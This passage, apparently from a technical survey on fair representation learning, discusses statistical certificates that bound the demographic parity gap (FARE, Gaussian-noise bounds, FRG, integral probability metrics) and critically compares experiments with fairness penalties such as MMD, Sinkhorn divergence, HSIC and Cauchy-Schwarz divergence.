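Let wᵢ be the share of all people in cell i, qᵢ(s) the share of that cell's people who belong to group s, and q(s) the group's share of the population. The best adversary guesses, in each cell, the group that is overrepresented there. Its balanced accuracy is

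BA = Σ wᵢ · max( qᵢ(0) / (2q(0)), qᵢ(1) / (2q(1)) )

and no head has a gap above 2·BA − 1. The certificate replaces the unknown quantities with upper limits:

1. Use the training data to bound the group shares q(0) and q(1). This is safe because they don't depend on the encoder.
2. On a held-out validation set, compute a confidence interval for the group shares in each cell. FARE uses Clopper-Pearson intervals, which are valid for any sample size, and divides the allowed error among the k cells. The result is an upper limit tᵢ on the max term for each cell.
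3. On another held-out set, average tᵢ over the people and add a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average can fall below the true one. Call the result S*.
4. Report 2S* − 1.

The three sources of error have probabilities of 0.5%, 4% and 0.5%, so the certificate holds with 95% confidence.

Take the earlier representation with three values and a true total variation of 0.10. Suppose that the groups are known to be equally large, which makes step 1 unnecessary, and that the validation set of 10,000 people matches the true proportions exactly.

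| Cell | People | Larger group's share | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4,500 | 55.6% (women) | 57.4% |
| b | 3,000 | 50.0% (equal) | 52.3% |
| c | 2,500 | 60.0% (men) | 62.4% |

If another 10,000 people fall into the cells in the same proportions, the average limit is 0.571. The Hoeffding margin adds 0.002, and the certificate is 0.146. With 1,000 people in each set, the certificate would be 0.24.

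Using more cells preserves more information but leaves fewer people in each cell. With 100 equally common cells and 10,000 people in the validation set, the certificate would be about 0.35 even if every cell were split exactly evenly between women and men.

FARE creates its cells with a decision tree, which splits people by one attribute at a time. It chooses each split to make the label more uniform within a cell while keeping the groups mixed, and a parameter sets the balance between these aims. Everyone in a leaf gets the same vector. The next table shows results for income prediction on Californian census data, with sex as the sensitive attribute. Always guessing the more common label would be 64% accurate.

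| Setting | Maximum leaves | Accuracy | Measured gap | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 3 | 73.5% | 0.001 | 0.028 |
| Fair | 50 | 77.7% | 0.004 | 0.082 |
| Balanced | 3 | 78.6% | 0.029 | 0.067 |
| Balanced | 50 | 80.5% | 0.049 | 0.191 |
| Accurate | 50 | 81.2% | 0.058 | 0.303 |

The certificate grows much faster than the measured gap, partly because the accurate setting allows smaller leaves and holds out only 10% of the training data for validation, compared with 50% in the fair setting. The two numbers also measure different things, since a head trained to predict income usually has a smaller gap than one built to discriminate.

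On the Health data, one FARE representation gave 79.3% accuracy, a measured gap of 0.262 and a certificate of 0.391. Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 more classifiers on it, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and every gap stayed below the certificate.

FARE's most accurate representations lost at most 1.5 percentage points of accuracy compared with classifiers trained on the original data. FARE can lose more on new tasks. For one group of medical conditions, with the gap limited to 0.20, FARE reached 74.4% accuracy, while the sigmoid metric of Kim and colleagues reached 78.3%. FARE's certificate for that representation was 0.55, and the sigmoid method had no certificate.

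The certificate works for any encoder with finitely many outputs. *Privacy for Fairness* (2024) describes a neural encoder that replaces its output with the nearest vector from a fixed list, so a data owner isn't limited to trees. The encoder still has to be trained for fairness. When Jovanović and colleagues formed cells by ordinary clustering, the gaps and the certificates were much worse than FARE's.

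A data owner who certifies twenty encoders on the same people and publishes the one with the lowest certificate no longer has 95% confidence. Dividing the 5% error by twenty restores that confidence but slightly widens the intervals.

### Adding noise to the representation

Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020), in *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*, asked which encoders allow an accurate estimate of the largest gap for every possible distribution of the data. Their answer uses the chi-squared mutual information between a person's attributes X and the representation Z:

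I(X; Z) = E[ p(Z | X) / p(Z) ] − 1

For an encoder without noise that uses K different outputs, this equals K − 1, so it acts as a count of distinguishable outputs. Gitiaux and Rangwala proved that for any auditing method using a sample of n people, there is a distribution on which the method misses, on average, at least a fraction (1 − 1/K)ⁿ of the largest gap. The proof assigns each output to a group by a coin flip, much like the random split above. With 10 billion outputs and 2,000 people, this fraction is practically 1.

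Gaussian noise keeps this information finite even when Z is continuous. Suppose every output has length at most r before noise of standard deviation σ is added to each coordinate. An auditor can then estimate each group's density by placing a Gaussian at each sampled person's noise-free output, and guess the group with the higher density. On average, this auditor misses at most

2 · exp( r² / (2σ²) ) · ( 1/√n₀ + 1/√n₁ )

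of the largest gap, where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of people sampled from the groups. The second column of the table shows how well a head could distinguish two people whose outputs are as far apart as possible, which indicates how much useful information can survive the noise.

| r/σ | Accuracy for the two most distant outputs | Bound with 10,000 people per group | People per group for a bound of 0.05 |
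|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 0.07 | 17,000 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.30 | 350,000 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 3.6 (useless) | 52 million |

r usually grows with the number of coordinates, although the formula doesn't contain that number. If each of 60 coordinates can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, r is about 7.7, and with σ = 1 the exponential factor is about 10¹³. This fits the rate in *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation* (2019), where the error for d coordinates is proportional to cᵈ/√n for some constant c.

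Jovanović and colleagues object that the bound holds only on average over samples, so it doesn't guarantee anything about the particular sample a data owner has. They also note that computing r for a neural network is intractable, but the data owner can easily avoid this by choosing r and shortening any output that exceeds it. The first objection is more serious, as the experiments show. Gitiaux and Rangwala compared the auditor's estimate with the gap of a new classifier trained to predict the sensitive attribute. They used points on two rolled-up surfaces, one per group, and small images in which the shape was the sensitive attribute.

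| Method | Surfaces: auditor, new classifier | Images: auditor, new classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary with cross-entropy | 0.05, 0.79 | 0.02, 0.54 |
| Adversary with absolute error | 0.04, 0.80 | 0.06, 0.39 |
| Noise | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.14, 0.20 |

Noise made the estimate far more reliable, but the new classifier's gap still exceeded the estimate on both data sets. Reconstruction error rose from 0.09 or less to 1.19 for the surfaces but stayed at 0.01 for the images. On Adult, the trade-off between accuracy and fairness was worse than with adversaries when gaps were small and better when they were larger.

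### A high-confidence bound for noisy vectors

Hore and Barber provide the missing guarantee for a particular sample. They study "blurred" total variation, the total variation between two distributions after the same noise has been added to both. They don't discuss fairness, but if a data owner publishes only noisy vectors, this is exactly the largest gap that any head can have. The bound takes four steps:

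1. Choose the noise before looking at the held-out data.
2. Place a copy of the noise density around each held-out woman's noise-free output and average the copies. Do the same for the men.
3. Compute the total variation between the two averages.
4. Add √( ln(1/α)/2 · (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) ), where α is the allowed error probability.

With 10,000 people per group and α = 5%, the added margin is 0.017. The method works because the value in step 3 is, on average, at least as large as the true one, and replacing one person can change it only slightly. This value has no simple formula, but it can be estimated with random draws. With 10,000 draws, the total margin becomes 0.033.

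This bound is valid for any distribution and any number of coordinates, but it can be too large to be useful. If the noise is small compared with the distances between people, the averages in step 2 hardly overlap, and the bound is close to 1 even for identical groups. Hore and Barber proved that no other valid method avoids this problem when people spread out in many dimensions. With a lot of noise the bound is small, but the representation then contains little information. The bound works best when the representation lies close to a low-dimensional plane, because the difficulty then depends on the dimension of the plane.

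The data owner must also publish only one noisy vector per person. A vendor who receives 100 independent versions can average them and reduce the noise to a tenth.

### Testing against a trained adversary

*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* introduces a method called FRG, which lets the user choose both the largest acceptable gap ε and the probability δ of exceeding it:

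1. Set aside part of the data, 10% of the training set in the experiments, for a final test.
2. Use the rest to train an encoder that is likely to pass, and then an adversary that predicts S from its output.
3. Pair women with men in the test data and subtract the adversary's prediction for one from its prediction for the other.
4. Compute a confidence interval for the average difference with Student's t-test. If both ends lie within ε of zero, release the encoder. Otherwise, report that no solution was found.

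FRG doesn't try another encoder after a failure, because repeated attempts on the same test data would eventually let an unfair encoder pass by luck.

By the theorem, the probability that FRG releases an encoder whose worst gap exceeds ε is at most δ. The theorem assumes an optimal adversary, meaning no function of Z has a larger gap. It also assumes independent samples and enough data for the t-test's normal approximation. In practice, the adversary is a trained network, and the confidence interval bounds only that network's gap.

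In the random split of 10 billion cells, an adversary that has never seen the cells in the test data can only guess. With 1,000 pairs and δ = 10%, the test would typically give an upper limit of about 0.05, although the true worst gap is 1. FRG's encoder adds Gaussian noise, but the test doesn't use it.

In the experiments, FRG was trained on 20 different samples for each setting. On Adult, ε ranged from 0.04 to 0.16, with δ = 10%. At least 90% of runs kept the gap below ε, including for new classifiers trained to predict the sensitive attribute, and at least 90% returned an encoder. Several earlier methods failed much more often. These results are good evidence about ordinary attackers, but they can't confirm the guarantee for every classifier, because the attackers were again trained networks.

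Strict settings can make a representation less useful for prediction or prevent FRG from returning one. With ε = 0.035 and δ = 1% on Adult, FRG returned a representation only when it trained with an extra safety margin. With a suitable margin, the representation predicted income with an AUC of 0.59, where 0.50 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. With larger margins, the AUC fell to 0.50.

The paper calls FARE's certificates loose, often several times larger than the desired ε, and FRG usually gave better predictions. But the two methods' guarantees aren't equivalent, because FARE's certificate covers every classifier without assuming anything about an adversary.

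The researchers also tried to remove that assumption by limiting mutual information. For ε = 0.20 on Adult, the bound they took from Gupta and colleagues required mutual information of at most 0.0044, which made the predictions poor. The sharper bound from Pinsker's inequality would allow 0.0177, four times as much. They rejected total variation because they knew of no function relating it to the parity gap, but total variation is equal to the largest possible parity gap.

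### Promises about a class of heads

An integral probability metric (IPM) considers only a restricted class of later heads, so it needs neither cells nor noise. In the random split of 10 billion cells, a head that accepts everyone above some cut-off has a gap of only about 0.00001, since any long interval contains almost equally many cells from each half. By the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result on estimating cumulative distributions, a sample of 10,000 people per group is enough to estimate the largest gap over all cut-offs to within 0.03 with 95% confidence, but it gives no useful bound for arbitrary heads.

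Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) gives a similar guarantee when the representation has many coordinates. With 10,000 people per group, the bound of Gretton and colleagues limits the error in estimating MMD to 0.08. If the measured value is 0.02, the two groups' average scores differ by at most 0.10 under every head of norm at most 1, whatever the data distribution.

Jovanović and colleagues don't accept such promises as practical certificates, because a data owner who publishes a representation can't control which models others train on it. A contract could require a certain kind of model, but Gitiaux and Rangwala point out that it would probably be incomplete, since the owner can't foresee every use. A vendor can also break the limit by accident, for example by rescaling the vectors before training.

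The owner can enforce the limit by keeping the representation on its own servers. Vendors then submit heads, and the owner checks each head's norm or slope before running it. A guarantee for smooth heads doesn't cover cut-offs applied to their scores, so the owner must also stop vendors from applying them.

However, an owner who can inspect every head can also measure each head's gap directly. With 10,000 held-out people per group, the margin of error is 0.019 for one head and 0.033 for a thousand heads together, provided that nobody used the held-out results to design the heads. An IPM guarantee is more useful when vendors keep revising their heads in response to those results, because it covers every head in the class.

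## Experiments that compare the measures

A certificate can be used to evaluate a finished representation, whichever measure its encoder was trained to minimise, but only experiments can show which measure trains the best encoder. Ideally, an experiment would change the measure and keep the data, the network and the tuning effort the same, but few come close.

### Three measures in one model

*A Unified Framework for Comparing Distribution Matching Methods* (Ko, Gong and colleagues, 2025) keeps the network and the form of the objective fixed and changes only the penalty, which is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), Sinkhorn divergence or an adversary. Each penalty is applied either to the representation or to the scores, the network's raw outputs before it turns them into probabilities. The data sets are Adult, COMPAS and ACS-T, which has census records of 172,508 people and is used to predict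 travel time. The table gives accuracy and the gap in positive predictions, averaged over ten random seeds.

| Penalty | Adult | COMPAS | ACS-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD on representations | 84.4%, 0.190 | 64.3%, 0.115 | 64.9%, 0.074 |
| Sinkhorn on representations | 84.5%, 0.189 | 66.4%, 0.125 | 51.0%, 0.0025 |
| Adversary on representations | 84.4%, 0.189 | 65.7%, 0.124 | 65.1%, 0.076 |
| MMD on scores | 84.4%, 0.191 | 65.2%, 0.114 | 64.6%, 0.039 |
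| Sinkhorn on scores | 84.4%, 0.187 | 58.8%, 0.055 | 66.7%, 0.082 |
| Adversary on scores | 84.3%, 0.192 | 65.8%, 0.123 | 65.1%, 0.078 |

None of the penalties had a visible effect on Adult, so that column can't be used to rank the measures. All six gaps are close to 0.189, the gap Zhao and Gordon measured without an adversary. Ko and colleagues chose each method's settings, including the fairness weight λ, by validation accuracy, which favours a weak penalty.

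The gap of 0.0025 for Sinkhorn divergence on ACS-T is the most striking result. The paper reports that accuracy fell by nearly 10%, but its table shows a fall of 14 percentage points. Always guessing the more common label would be about 51.5% accurate, so the head had learned practically nothing. The low average gap for Sinkhorn on COMPAS scores is also doubtful. Its standard deviation over the seeds was 0.051, almost as large as the gap, and accuracy varied by more than five points, so the head probably learned practically nothing in some of those runs too.

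The best evidence for any one measure comes from applying MMD to the ACS-T scores. This gave about half the gap of most other methods, and accuracy was at most half a point lower than with the methods applied to representations.

Ko and colleagues also varied the fairness weight λ over a millionfold range on ACS-T. The standard deviation of the gap across that range was 0.033 with MMD on scores, so λ gave control over the trade-off, but only 0.0014 with MMD on representations. For a data owner, the second result means that raising λ had almost no effect, though the paper counts such insensitivity as robustness.

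### Whitening

On the Adult dataset, the Sinkhorn divergence between the groups' representations was 0.046 when the encoder was trained on that divergence, 11.3 when it was trained on MMD and 11.8 when it was trained against an adversary. The first value is more than 240 times smaller than the others because the encoder trained on the Sinkhorn divergence had mostly shrunk its output. The gap was 0.19 for all three encoders.

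To make the distances comparable, Ko and colleagues whiten the representations before measuring them:

1. Compute the covariance matrix Σ of the representations and write it as UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are perpendicular directions and Λ holds the variance along each.
2. Replace each centred representation z by Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ z. Every direction now has variance 1, and no two are correlated.
3. Compute the distance between the groups.

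An earlier version of the manuscript then rotated the result back to the original axes, but a rotation leaves distances unchanged.

Whitening reveals the group information in the output of the earlier encoder, (U, U + 0.001·S), where U is unrelated to the group. If the groups are equally large, it raises the Wasserstein distance between them from 0.001 to 2. On Adult, whitening brought the three Sinkhorn divergences to between 98.8 and 99.1, so the apparent advantage of training on Sinkhorn divergence disappeared. On ACS-T, the divergence rose from 30.6 to 98.0 for MMD training, from 0.05 to 99.8 for Sinkhorn training and from 25.3 to 95.0 for adversarial training.

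However, whitening gives a direction with almost no variance the same weight as a useful one, so it amplifies noise as well as hidden information about the group. When the representation has many dimensions, sampling error can also dominate the distance, which might explain why the whitened values are so similar. Because Ko and colleagues whiten only for evaluation, the encoder can still shrink its output during training.

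### Matching scores instead of representations

Ko and colleagues recommend matching the scores, because when they varied λ on ACS-T, this gave smaller gaps at the same or higher accuracy. One reason is that scores have a fixed meaning, so shrinking them makes the predictions less confident and raises the task loss.

The comparison's design also favours penalties on scores, because it measures the gap of the head trained with the encoder, and a penalty on that head's scores targets this gap directly. The result therefore applies to people who control the final model. A data owner who publishes representations needs a test with new heads.

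Shi and colleagues tested their penalty, which is based on distance covariance, by freezing the encoder, discarding its head and training a new head with no fairness penalty. Across five data sets, accuracy changed by at most 0.65 percentage points.

They also compared their distance covariance method with a cross-entropy version of LAFTR, the adversarial method of Madras and colleagues, that targets equalised odds. The task was to predict from photographs whether a person is young, with gender as the sensitive attribute. Without a fairness method, accuracy was 85.0%, and the rate of positive predictions among people with a positive label differed by 26.7 points between genders. LAFTR reduced this gap to 2.2 points with 82.1% accuracy, and distance covariance reduced it to 2.4 points with 79.5% accuracy. An adversary can therefore still perform as well as a closed formula, at least on this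 task.

### Penalties on predictions

*Fairness via Independence* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared more measures, mostly by applying them to a model's predictions. It tested a penalty on the difference in average prediction, MMD, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a mutual-information penalty called Prejudice Remover, and the paper's own proposal, the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence. The table shows results on Adult with gender as the sensitive attribute, averaged over ten splits of the data. The equal-opportunity gap is the difference between men's and women's rates of positive predictions, among people who actually have high incomes.

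| Penalty | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equal-opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 16.52% | 8.43% |
| Difference in averages | 82.4% | 1.29% | 20.15% |
| MMD | 81.9% | 2.47% | 17.53% |
| HSIC | 82.9% | 2.66% | 18.47% |
| Mutual information | 81.8% | 0.71% | 12.45% |
| KL divergence | not reported | 2.77% | 10.42% |
| Cauchy-Schwarz | 83.3% | 2.42% | 2.27% |

The mutual-information penalty has the smallest parity gap, and Cauchy-Schwarz has by far the smallest equal-opportunity gap. The other penalties make that gap larger than it is with no penalty. This is to be expected when 31% of men but only 11% of women have high incomes. A head that accepts the top 20% of each group could accept every high-earning woman but at most 65% of high-earning men.

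The good result for Cauchy-Schwarz is harder to explain. With such different base rates, a useful head can close both gaps only by accepting low-earning women more often than low-earning men. The penalty does not require this, since it compares all women with all men and never uses the label. Yet across five data sets with two sensitive attributes each, Cauchy-Schwarz had the smallest equal-opportunity gap in nine of ten cases. It had the smallest parity gap in five, and mutual information had the smallest in four.

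### The Cauchy-Schwarz divergence

The divergence compares how much two densities overlap with how much each overlaps with itself:

D_CS(P₀, P₁) = −ln [ (∫ p₀(z) p₁(z) dz)² / ( ∫ p₀(z)² dz · ∫ p₁(z)² dz ) ]

It is symmetric, equals zero when the densities are the same, and is infinite when they don't overlap. To estimate it from samples, Liu and colleagues place a Gaussian bump on each person's prediction, which gives

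D_CS ≈ ln A₀₀ + ln A₁₁ − 2 ln A₀₁

where A₀₀ and A₁₁ are the average kernel similarities within the groups and A₀₁ is the average similarity across them. Squared MMD uses the same three averages without the logarithms. MMD is the distance between the groups' average feature vectors, while the Cauchy-Schwarz estimate depends only on the angle between them. For the earlier example with women at 0 and 1 and men at 1 and 2, the estimate is 0.627.

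The logarithms help most when the groups are far apart. If each group is a single point, the distance between them is θ and the kernel has width σ, then the estimate is θ²/σ². At θ = 5 and σ = 1, its slope with respect to θ is 10, compared with 0.00004 for squared MMD.

The width still matters a great deal. Predictions lie between 0 and 1, so the estimate can't exceed 1/σ², which is 0.01 at width 10. A penalty that small barely affects training unless the fairness weight is large. When Liu and colleagues varied the width on Adult, the parity gap ranged from 3.4% to 22.2%. At width 10, which they say they used in their main experiments, the gap was 20.3%, larger than with no penalty and far above the 2.42% in their main table. Elsewhere in the paper, they say they set the width by the median rule.

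At width 1, the gap was 3.4% but accuracy was 24.8%. The share of people with high incomes is also 24.8%, so the model probably predicted a high income for almost everybody. In a second test in the same paper, with the same Gaussian kernel and width, accuracy was 84.7% and the gap was 5.6%. These contradictions make it hard to know which settings produced the main results.

### Why a smaller measure is not a better guarantee

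Liu and colleagues argue that Cauchy-Schwarz divergence gives a tighter bound than KL divergence because it is never larger for Gaussian distributions. That inequality is false as stated. If group 0 has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and group 1 has mean 3 and standard deviation 2, the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence is 2.02 and KL(P₀ ‖ P₁) is 1.44. The proof uses a formula that equals half the divergence defined in the paper, and the inequality holds for that half. When the standard deviations are equal, the full divergence equals KL.

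Even a correct inequality wouldn't show that the measure controls the gap better. One hundredth of the KL divergence is always smaller than the KL divergence, but minimising it offers no extra protection. A guarantee requires a measure that is large whenever some head has a large gap. *f-FERM* (2023) proves a more relevant result, that a family of f-divergences includes or gives upper bounds on several common measures of unfairness, including the parity gap.

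Cauchy-Schwarz divergence can be small even when the gap in acceptance rates is large. Suppose half of the women and half of the men have scores spread evenly between 0.100 and 0.101. The other women have scores spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.4, and the other men between 0.6 and 0.7. A cut-off at 0.5 accepts half of the men and no women, a gap of 0.50. The Cauchy-Schwarz divergence is only 0.02, because squaring the densities gives nearly all the weight to the narrow range that the groups share. The kernel estimate with width 1 is also about 0.02. KL divergence is infinite, and Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.35. If the KL divergence were 0.02, the gap could be at most 0.10.

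The experiments may still show that Cauchy-Schwarz divergence is a useful training signal, but the bound doesn't explain why.

### Larger benchmarks

*FFB*, the Fair Fairness Benchmark (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023), reports 45,079 experiments on tabular, image and text data. It compares a penalty on the difference in average prediction, Prejudice Remover, HSIC, LAFTR and an adversary that receives only the predictions. HSIC gave the best trade-off overall, especially on tabular data, but did worse on images. The adversary on predictions was unstable, and changing its weight had no predictable effect. Not all adversarial methods had this problem, since LAFTR's fairness was the steadiest during training.

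HSIC's success is also indirect evidence for MMD, because with two groups, HSIC between predictions and S equals a constant times the squared MMD between the groups' predictions. If S is coded as 0 or 1 and the kernel on S is a Gaussian of width 1, the constant for gender on Adult is 0.038. λ must then be about 26 times as large with HSIC as with squared MMD to give the same training objective.

Any difference between Liu and colleagues' results for HSIC and MMD must therefore come from something other than the measures themselves. In their list of penalties, MMD is applied to representations and HSIC to predictions, and the kernels and tuning may differ too.

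In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) used seven image data sets to test methods including LAFTR and a penalty on the difference in averages. Many methods didn't reliably beat a carefully tuned model with no fairness penalty, but a combination of data augmentations improved fairness without losing accuracy. They criticise *FFB* for doing too little tuning.

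However, they choose models by the difference in accuracy between the groups and prefer those that make neither group's accuracy worse. A penalty can equalise positive predictions and still not meet these criteria.

### What distorts the comparisons

Tuning can matter more than the measure. Tan and colleagues found that the optimiser and its learning rate affected both accuracy and fairness, while network depth and batch size mattered less. A new method can easily look better than older ones if its inventors tune it more carefully. Liu and colleagues tried 15 fairness weights for Cauchy-Schwarz, from 0.000001 to 150, but only eight for mutual information, from 0.05 to 1, and they list none for MMD.

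A single λ per method also gives a poor comparison, because each method stops at a different point on its trade-off. Zhong and Tandon (2023), in *Learning Fair Classifiers via Min-Max F-divergence Regularization*, compare whole curves instead. If one classifier has 84% accuracy and a gap of 0.16, and another has 80% accuracy and a gap of 0.04, tossing a coin for each person to choose which classifier to use gives 82% accuracy and a gap of at most 0.10. One can therefore join each method's points with straight lines and compare the areas under the curves.

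Papers also differ in how they prepare the data. Han and colleagues found that published accuracies on Adult differed by up to 17 percentage points between papers. Some data sets are unsuitable for testing fairness because a model without a penalty already has a tiny or very unstable gap. On a census task about moving house, the gap between men and women was 0.18%, with a standard deviation of 0.17 over ten runs. On the German credit data, which has only 1,000 people, it was 7.4%, with a standard deviation of 4.4.

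Chance alone produces gaps in small test sets. Suppose the test set is a fifth of COMPAS, which has about four times as many men as women, and a fair head accepts 45% of each group on average. The measured gap would average about 2.9 percentage points. Liu and colleagues report gaps of 1.30 points for Cauchy-Schwarz and 1.84 for HSIC on these data. Their gaps may be below 2.9 because they used larger test sets or compared average scores, which vary less than yes-or-no decisions. In either case, the small difference between the two gaps is weak evidence for one measure over the other. On Adult, the same calculation with an acceptance rate of 20% gives 0.7 points, about the size of the gap for mutual information.

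Repeating an experiment with new seeds shows how much training varies, but it doesn't remove sampling error if every run is tested on the same people. Splitting the data again for each run helps, although the splits share some people. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* trained every method on 20 randomly drawn training sets and used the same kinds of downstream model for all of them. But two of the encoders it compared were trained without a task label and the others with one, so differences in accuracy don't come only from the fairness measure.

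Researchers should also avoid scoring a method only by the quantity it minimised. In Liu and colleagues' table, the penalty on the difference in averages does very well on parity but very badly on equal opportunity. *FFB* reports several fairness metrics, including the area between the groups' cumulative score curves. That area is the Wasserstein distance between the groups' scores, so it would also favour a method trained to minimise that distance.

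How fair a representation appears depends on the classifier used to audit it. In the earlier MMD experiment on faces, logistic regression recovered almost no information about gender, but a support vector machine recovered a lot. *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) tests its encoders both with logistic regression, the kind of classifier they were designed to resist, and with deep networks outside that class.
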